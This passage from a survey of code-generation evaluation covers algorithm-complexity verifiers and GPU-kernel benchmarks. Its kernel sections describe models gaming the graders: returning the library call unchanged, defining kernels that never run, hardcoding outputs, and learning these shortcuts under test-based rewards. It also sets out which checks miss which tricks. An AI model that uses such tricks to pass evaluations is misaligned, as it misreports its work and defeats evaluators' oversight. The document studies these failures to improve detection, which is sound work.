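The second layer uses *algorithm tags*, labels such as `lazy_segment_tree` and `prefix_sum_only`. Each problem has required and forbidden tags, and the verifier assigns a tag only if it finds certain structures in the code. For a lazy segment tree, it looks for a recursive function that queries or updates a range and passes pending changes down before calling itself.

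Like the syntax patterns for open-source Java, these rules match only the versions their authors thought of. Some programmers write segment trees with loops instead of recursion. Others leave pending additions where they are and add them up when answering a query. Both versions can take O(log n) time per operation, but neither fits the rule as the researchers describe it.

Other evidence the verifier accepts for a tag is too loose. The verifier counts splitting a range at its midpoint in a recursive function as a sign of a segment tree, but merge sort does the same. It also uses class names, which a model can assign regardless of what the code does.

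A required tag can also demand more than the problem did. If the problem states only limits, any method that meets them complies.

The third layer measures running time. The verifier times the program at six input sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 32,000, and takes the median of five runs at each size. It then fits the formula

T(n) = c nᵃ (log n)ᵍ

where T(n) is the running time, c depends on details such as the speed of the machine, and a and g describe the growth. Merge sort has a = 1 and g = 1, while bubble sort on shuffled lists has a = 2 and g = 0. The verifier flags a program as too slow if its fitted a exceeds the target by more than 0.15.

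A program counts as optimal only if the combined evidence from the three layers supports that verdict. If the evidence is incomplete, the verdict is "uncertain" and the program gets no credit. *SwiftSolve* (2025) fits a single slope to the running times on logarithmic scales. If the slope is ambiguous, for example between 1.3 and 1.7, it asks GPT-4.1 to choose a complexity class. This always produces an answer, but AlgoBench's "uncertain" is more useful to an evaluator who can review the difficult cases themselves.

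### What running time can show

Suppose an evaluator doubles the input from 100,000 to 200,000 elements. The running time of an O(n log n) program grows by a factor of

2 × log(200,000) / log(100,000) ≈ 2.12,

while quadratic time grows by a factor of 4. Even rough timings can distinguish these.

However, merge sort, heap sort and a call to `sorted` all take O(n log n) time on shuffled lists, so all three pass. Timing can show that a supposed merge sort is not behaving like bubble sort, but it cannot confirm that the program uses merge sort. An evaluator would need to read the code or compare traces, as in the study of anagram programs.

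A slow program may still use the right algorithm. Chambon and colleagues give the example of a breadth-first search that keeps its waiting vertices in a Python list. Each call to `queue.pop(0)` shifts all the remaining elements, so the search can take quadratic time in the number of vertices. Rejecting this program is correct if the request required linear time, but wrong if the request only named breadth-first search.

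Reading the code does not always reveal its complexity either. Chambon and colleagues point out that a Python loop appending characters to a string looks quadratic but is linear in practice, because the interpreter can extend the string in place. Adding the otherwise useless line `t = s` inside the loop makes it quadratic.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. A quicksort that uses the first element as its pivot takes quadratic time on sorted lists. If the evaluator times it only on shuffled lists, it will appear to meet an O(n log n) limit that it exceeds in the worst case.

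Small inputs can completely hide differences in speed. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-tested four benchmarks that pair ordinary solutions with supposedly faster ones. They ran each solution 30 times on the benchmarks' own tests, and only 94 of the 1,538 supposedly faster versions (6.11%) were significantly faster. They then examined 308 of the others by hand. In 209, the change should plausibly have helped, but the tests were too easy to show it. The other 99 contained no meaningful improvement.

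AlgoBench's larger inputs reduce this problem, but its formula is hard to fit. As n increases from 1,000 to 32,000, log n grows by only about half. A suitably scaled n^1.12 stays within about 1.2% of n log n at all six sizes, so a higher a can compensate for a lower g. If the verifier fits both freely, random timing errors of 3% would produce a standard error of about 0.17 in a, above the 0.15 tolerance. Fixing g at the value for the target complexity would reduce that standard error to about 0.01.

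### How accurate the verifier was

The researchers tested the verifier on 280 labelled programs: 80 optimal reference solutions, 80 old solutions that were no longer optimal, 60 brute-force programs and 60 programs written by models. The *false-optimal* rate is the share that the verifier wrongly accepted as optimal.

| Evidence used | False-optimal | Wrongly judged suboptimal | Uncertain | Agreed with the label |
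|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 9.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% |
| Static analysis only | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 86.9% |
| Static analysis and tags | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 89.2% |
| All three layers | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 91.8% |

Running time was the least reliable evidence on its own. Static analysis did much better, and adding tags improved the results further. Adding running time as well lowered the false-optimal rate from 3.4% to 2.1%, a difference of about four programs, but left more programs uncertain.

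The claim that all three layers gave the highest agreement is doubtful. The first two rows each add up to 100%, as they should if the four outcomes cover every program, but the last row adds up to 103.9%. If its other three figures are right, the agreement is 87.9%, slightly below the result without timing. Timing would still reduce false acceptances, but would increase false rejections and uncertain verdicts.

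The sample also makes the task easier than checking real submissions. Models wrote only 60 of the 280 programs, and the paper gives no separate error rate for them. The 2.1% false-optimal rate is about six programs. If models wrote all six, the rate for model-written programs would be 10%.

### Results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5

The most recent models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5:

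| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems: pass@1 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Original problems: time-optimal | 85.2% | 77.7% |
| Altered problems: pass@1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Altered problems: pass@5 | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Altered problems: time-optimal | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| Altered problems: fell back on the old algorithm | 19.2% | 12.8% |

Newer models have overtaken both. *PerfArena* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra, but it ranks models by the running time, memory and energy use of their correct programs. These measurements do not show whether a program meets a particular complexity limit.

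The fall in pass@1 on the altered problems is too large to dismiss as chance. The percentages appear to refer to a set of 52 problems, in which case GPT-5.4 solved 48 of the originals and 29 of the altered versions. But many of the altered problems are also harder, so the fall does not measure only a failure to abandon the old algorithm.

The researchers also tried giving the models the original problem and its solution, with a warning not to copy it. GPT-5.4's pass@1 on the altered problems rose to 70.7%, but its use of the old algorithm also rose, from 19.2% to 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's pass@1 rose to 72.1%, and its use of the old algorithm rose to 17.7%.

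Another prompt comes closer to requesting an algorithm directly by stating the required complexity, the expected kind of algorithm and the kinds to avoid. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini's pass@1 rose from 44.3% to 67.2%, and its use of the old algorithm fell from 18.2% to 11.8%.

The time-optimal rates are harder to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on the altered problems, 60.9%, is higher than its pass@1. That would be impossible if both figures described the same single attempts, because only correct solutions count as time-optimal. The paper elsewhere compares the time-optimal rate with pass@5, so a model may get credit for one optimal solution among several attempts.

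The tables also cover different numbers of problems (11, 52 or 420). GPT-4o's pass@1 on the altered problems is 50.0% in one table and 72.7% in another. Its drop from the original problems to the altered ones is 26.9 points in one comparison and zero in another. Adding updates to a static problem is the hardest alteration for GPT-4o in one table (31.3% pass@1) but ties for the easiest in another (66.7%). In the set of 11, one problem changes a score by nine points.

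AlgoBench states in one passage that the time-optimal rate is 4–8 points below pass@1 across different changes of algorithm, but none of the seven models in its comparison table has a gap in that range. The models' time-optimal rates range from 18.2 points below pass@1 to 18.1 points above it. These figures cannot show what share of passing programs used an unsuitable algorithm.

### A knapsack problem with weak tests

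On one altered problem, GT003, every sampled program passed the tests, but none received credit as optimal. GT003 is a *knapsack* problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The models wrote greedy programs, but the problem needs dynamic programming.

A small example shows why greedy choices can fail. Suppose the limit is 10, and the items have these weights and values:

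| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

A program that always takes the item with the highest value per unit of weight takes A first. Then neither B nor C fits, so the program returns 12. The right answer is 18, from B and C together. Dynamic programming finds this answer by storing the best value for each smaller weight limit and using those results to decide whether to add each item.

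The greedy programs for GT003 were therefore wrong, and the tests did not catch them. One well-chosen input would have, whereas no output test could catch `return sorted(xs)`.

The verifier was still useful here, since its check on the algorithm revealed a mistake that the tests had missed. But GT003 distorts the comparison between correctness and complexity. Of the 11 problems, GPT-4o passed eight and had time-optimal solutions to seven, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed seven and had time-optimal solutions to six. GT003 must account for the difference in both cases, so each model's gap comes from one incorrect program rather than a correct program with a slow algorithm.

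It also inflates the scores on problems designed to defeat greedy algorithms. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each passed only one of the three problems in this group. That problem must have been GT003, which every model passed, so none of these three models solved any problem in the group correctly.

Other contest tests have similar gaps. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a wrong program that passed a benchmark's tests for a problem about removing pairs of neighbouring elements, but failed on a newly generated input. *AutoCode* (2025) tries to prevent such cases by creating inputs that make common greedy algorithms fail and inputs that catch programs with the wrong time complexity.

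Tests can miss slow code as well as wrong answers. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an automatic judge examined a program that had scored full marks on the official USA Computing Olympiad tests. After solving the main problem, the program ran an unnecessary loop that took n² steps, where n was the size of the largest group of equal items. The judge generated an input with a group large enough to make the program exceed the time limit.

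### Stating the complexity in the request

*AlgoSkill* (2026) reports the share of correct solutions that are time-optimal, which AlgoBench's tables leave unclear. Its 200 generated problems belong to ten families of algorithms with known optimal complexities. With direct prompting, 45% of a model's correct solutions were time-optimal, compared with 89% with the paper's own method for guiding the model's choice of algorithm. The other correct solutions, 55% and 11% respectively, were slower than necessary.

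BigO(Bench) prompts state the required complexity. They may ask for an O(n log n) solution to one problem and an O(n²) solution to another, even if a faster one exists. Chambon and colleagues ran each program on its tests, then measured its time or memory use as the inputs grew. They chose the complexity class that best fitted the measurements, with a preference for simpler classes. A program passed only if it was correct and belonged to the *requested* class, so one that was faster than requested failed.

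The evaluation covered 14 models, all older than the current leading ones. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra scored highest on correctness alone, with 80.0% on the problems used for time complexity. Its score fell to 33.5% when the program also had to belong to the requested time class. It scored 51.8% when asked for the most efficient class available. An older Llama model that received no complexity requirement still scored 12.1%, so some programs match the requested class by coincidence.

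The measured time classes matched human labels for 84% of 125 sampled programs. The project's web page, Meta's *Can LLMs Generate Code with Controlled Time and Space Complexity?*, gives an earlier figure of 92%. Measurement errors could account for some of the models' failures, but probably not for most of the fall from 80.0% to 33.5%.

When the researchers measured 12,800 programs three times each, any two runs agreed on about 97% of the programs. One of the most common disagreements was between O(n) and O(n log n), which an evaluator would need to distinguish to tell a single pass through a list from a sort.

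Some complexity classes are impossible to separate by measurement. For example, union-find takes slightly more than constant time per operation when it shortens its search paths efficiently. The extra factor stays below 4 for any input a computer could handle, so no timing test can distinguish the total running time from linear time.

Chambon and colleagues also note that the models often failed to produce solutions in the less efficient complexity classes, although there is an easy way to do it. A model asked for an O(n log n) solution could add a sort to a linear one and never use the sorted result. The program would pass the tests and have the requested complexity.

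## GPU kernels that hand the work back to a library

A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of small calculations at once. A *GPU kernel* is a small program written to run on one, for example to multiply two matrices. Most people who build neural networks use PyTorch, a free library whose kernels specialists have already tuned, and never write their own. Faster kernels save money and electricity, so researchers now ask language models to write them.

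In the usual task, the model receives a short PyTorch program and must write a version that uses custom kernels. An evaluator then checks that both programs return the same output and measures which is faster. The model may use any algorithm for an operation such as matrix multiplication, but its own kernel must do the computation instead of the library.

### A copy of the reference passes every test

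Here is a condensed solution to a matrix multiplication task:

```python
class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, A, B):
        return torch.matmul(A, B)
```

The original program also calls `torch.matmul`, so the model has only renamed the class. The two programs return the same output for every input, so no output test can distinguish them.

Code that hands the work back to PyTorch matches PyTorch's output better than a genuine kernel would. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A custom kernel will often add numbers in a different order from PyTorch's, so evaluators have to allow small differences. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows differences of up to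 0.001.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks of this kind. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication or convolution (which slides a small grid of weights across an image). Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a skilled programmer could combine into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. A solution counts as correct if it matches PyTorch on five random inputs. The speed measure is

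fast_p = (tasks with a correct solution more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks).

The main reported metric is fast_1. A copy runs at about the same speed as the original, so small timing errors can determine whether it counts as faster.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement, *KernelBench*, describes the task as replacing PyTorch layers with custom implementations. A model may use any programming library and choose which operations to replace. A solution that replaces nothing clearly fails the task, but one that replaces only one of five operations is harder to judge.

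*KernelBench v0.1*, a later publication from the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common ways that models avoid the task. Some programs call PyTorch or cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, and others define a kernel but never use it. The publication recommends inspecting any high-scoring output carefully.

They also suggest comparing running times with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most 990 trillion a second at the precision in their example, so a time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong. This check catches programs that skip the calculation, but a library call passes because it does the whole calculation.

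### How many apparent solutions failed a closer check

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. They compared these models with others on KernelBench by pass@10, drawing ten programs per task, and scored the programs with and without a check that the Triton code did the required work. The check combined fixed rules with a language-model judge.

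Each level has 100 tasks, so these figures are both counts and percentages:

| Model | Level 1, without the check | Level 1, with it | Level 2, without the check | Level 2, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |
| TritonRL, taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
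| TritonRL, taught by GPT-OSS | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

AutoTriton is a small model trained for Triton programming (Li, Wang and colleagues, *AutoTriton*, 2025). It appeared to solve 94 Level 2 tasks, but the check rejected every correct program for 93 of them. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS lost about four-fifths of their apparent Level 2 solutions.

Library use explains only some of these losses. The judge also rejected kernels that just copied their input, skipped a required step or returned hardcoded values, and it may have made mistakes.

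The judge's instructions were also stricter than the training prompt. Woo and colleagues told the model to replace "as many PyTorch operators as possible", while the judge had to reject any program that left part of the core computation to PyTorch's high-level functions. A program that replaced four operations out of five arguably followed the prompt. This matters most on Level 2, where a program has several operations to replace, so the drop from 94 to 1 probably combines evasion with partial solutions that followed the prompt.

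### What each check catches

Li and colleagues used the simplest check, a static search for the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Tehrani and colleagues also used static analysis, but they started from the class that the evaluator runs, followed every name it refers to, and required at least one custom kernel among them.

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records which Triton kernels start while a program runs, and rejects the program if none do. It runs each program in both PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because some programs use their kernel in only one.

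Tehrani and colleagues saw six kinds of substitution while training GPT-5. Grouping them shows what the three checks can detect:

| What the program does | Looking for the marker | Following references | Recording what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the library and defines no kernel | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Defines a kernel but never refers to it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Uses its kernel only in a branch that never runs | Missed | Missed | Caught |
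| Runs a kernel that changes nothing, or ignores its result | Missed | Missed | Missed |

One of Woo and colleagues' examples of invalid code belongs in the third row. The program leaves a three-dimensional convolution to PyTorch and uses its Triton kernel only to add a bias (a constant for each output channel). This layer has no bias by default, so the kernel never runs.

The last row needs an LLM judge or a human reader. Tehrani and colleagues have GPT-5 review programs that pass the reference check. They give it a list of known tricks and let it report new ones.

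Another approach is to ban library functions by name, as with `sorted` in the `top_k` assignment. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave no reward to code containing PyTorch's `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`. Such bans are hard to word well. Another of Woo and colleagues' examples creates two `nn.Linear` layers only to store their weights and does the linear calculations in its own kernel, but calls `torch.bmm` for a different multiplication. A ban on `nn.Linear` would reject the program for storing weights, which is harmless, while a ban limited to `torch.nn` functions would miss the call to `torch.bmm`.

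KernelBench now also has a static checker that lets evaluators choose whether to forbid some PyTorch operations (simonguozirui, 2025, *Static Kernel Code Checker*). simonguozirui warns that the checker's list of patterns is incomplete and does not replace runtime checks.

AutoTriton's results on Level 1 depend heavily on which check is used. Li and colleagues found six programs without the marker. Liu and colleagues, who recorded what ran, found evasion in about 10% of AutoTriton's programs. Woo and colleagues' stricter check removed 30 of its 87 apparent solutions. These differences are large, although the studies used different samples and the last figure counts tasks instead of programs.

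There is less evidence on how often the judges make mistakes. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to examine 453 programs that had beaten PyTorch. Both judges flagged the same six programs, and a manual review found that two of them were legitimate. The judges were looking for shortcuts that worked only on the test inputs, so this is weak evidence of how well they detect library use. Reviewing flagged programs also can't reveal what both judges missed.

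### When the request allows library code

Some prompts explicitly allow a mix of custom kernels and library calls. The prompt in *daVinci-kernel* (2026) tells the model that it may replace some operations with Triton kernels and "leave others unchanged". A check that rejects every PyTorch call would then fail programs that follow the prompt. Accepting any program with a working kernel would be too lenient, because the kernel may do almost nothing.

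Liu and colleagues measure the custom kernels' share of total GPU time. In one program, the model had replaced only a simple summation, and its kernel took 0.014% of the time. Even if that kernel took no time, the program would be only 0.014% faster. In another program, which Liu and colleagues present as a success, custom kernels took 86.15% of the time. That program still left a convolution to the library, because the small model struggled to match Nvidia's version. Woo and colleagues' instructions would require their judge to reject it.

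A kernel can take up a large share of the running time because it is slow, even if it does little of the work. Suppose a PyTorch program spends 9 milliseconds on a multiplication and 1 on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A custom ReLU that also takes 1 millisecond accounts for 10% of the time, while a badly written one that takes 9 milliseconds accounts for 50% for the same work.

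During training, Liu and colleagues reward a correct program with 1, plus its speed relative to PyTorch, plus the custom share. The good ReLU scores 1 + 1 + 0.10 = 2.10 and the slow one scores 1 + 0.56 + 0.50 = 2.06, so the speed term just outweighs the misleading share. But they also discard training samples with a share of 30% or less and keep all those above 40%, which would remove the good ReLU and keep the slow one. An evaluator who sets a minimum share should therefore check speed as well.

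Zhang and colleagues address library use without forbidding it. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which PyTorch can use for ordinary 32-bit numbers when the programmer turns on the TF32 setting. KernelBench had left this setting off for the PyTorch reference, so a program that only called cuBLAS with those circuits enabled could look much faster than PyTorch, although it contained no new multiplication kernel.

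They turned the setting on for the reference and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negated inputs. GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from an average of 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. On Level 2, the new setting alone reduced its average from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests caught programs that worked only for particular values, which are similar to the hardcoded answers to Project Euler problems. The tests can't catch library calls, because those work for negative numbers too.

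With the fairer reference, a program gains little by calling the library, but the evaluator still does not learn whether the program's own code or the library did the computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change penalises models that sensibly leave an operation to cuBLAS. Calling cuBLAS may be the right decision for someone who just wants a fast program, as using Python's built-in sort was for the payroll programmer.

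### What happens when training rewards passing tests

*Reinforcement learning* scores a model's attempts and changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Baronio and colleagues scored a correct kernel at 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. Without their extra rules, a copy of the reference would score about 1.3, a genuine kernel that took twice as long as PyTorch would score 0.8, and one with a bug would score zero. A model that is still learning to write kernels would therefore score higher by copying. They report that a smaller model they tried exploited the scoring in such ways and failed to learn the task.

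Li and colleagues measured the effect directly. They first trained their model on example programs, then used reinforcement learning. In one version, a program earned the reward by passing the tests. In the other, it also had to contain the marker for a Triton kernel. They counted the programs without the marker on KernelBench Level 1 and on TritonBench-T, a set of 166 tasks based on PyTorch functions:

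| Training | KernelBench Level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 66 |
| Examples only | 4 | 4 |
| Examples, then rewards for passing tests | 25 | 18 |
| Examples, then rewards for passing tests with a marked kernel | 6 | 5 |

Rewarding test results alone raised the count from 4 to 25 on one benchmark and from 4 to 18 on the other. Each row describes a single trained model, so another training run might give different numbers. But chance is a less likely explanation because the count rose on both benchmarks.

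The penalty brought the counts back down, but the model could avoid it by writing very little Triton. Li and colleagues found programs that used a custom kernel for ReLU and left the harder convolution to PyTorch, and others that defined a kernel but never called it. The counts of 6 and 5 therefore understate how often the penalised model still relied on PyTorch.

Woo and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter penalty helps. In their tests, the base model AutoTriton was trained from wrote at least one valid Triton program, though not necessarily one with correct output, for 49 of the Level 2 tasks, while AutoTriton did so for only 11. When they trained the same base model with their method, the figure rose to 86, and 17 tasks had a solution that was both valid and correct, compared with one for AutoTriton. The training examples also differed, so the penalty may not explain the whole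 improvement.

The paper concludes that its main model learned to write code without shortcuts, citing a gap of at most three points between the model's Level 1 scores with and without the check. On Level 2, the gap for the version taught by DeepSeek-R1 was 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning, while the gap for the version taught by GPT-OSS fell from 12 points to 7. The choice of teacher seems to have mattered more on Level 2 than the penalty did. One reason may be that the reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, where a model has fewer chances to leave part of the work to PyTorch.

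Models can also learn to hand work to a library by imitating their training examples. KernelLLM, which was trained only on examples, produced more programs that failed Woo and colleagues' check than the model it was built from did. Its examples came from KernelBook, which includes compiler-generated code. In one KernelBook program, a library routine does the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias.

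Throughout training, Liu and colleagues rejected programs that ran no Triton kernel. The share of such programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%, but they measured this with the same check they used for the reward, and a trivial kernel can pass it. Without the check, progress stopped after about 50 training steps. They added the reward for a larger share of GPU time because their models kept replacing only easy operations. With their full method, the share of attempts that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch rose from 5.6% to 20.0% for the smaller of their two models.
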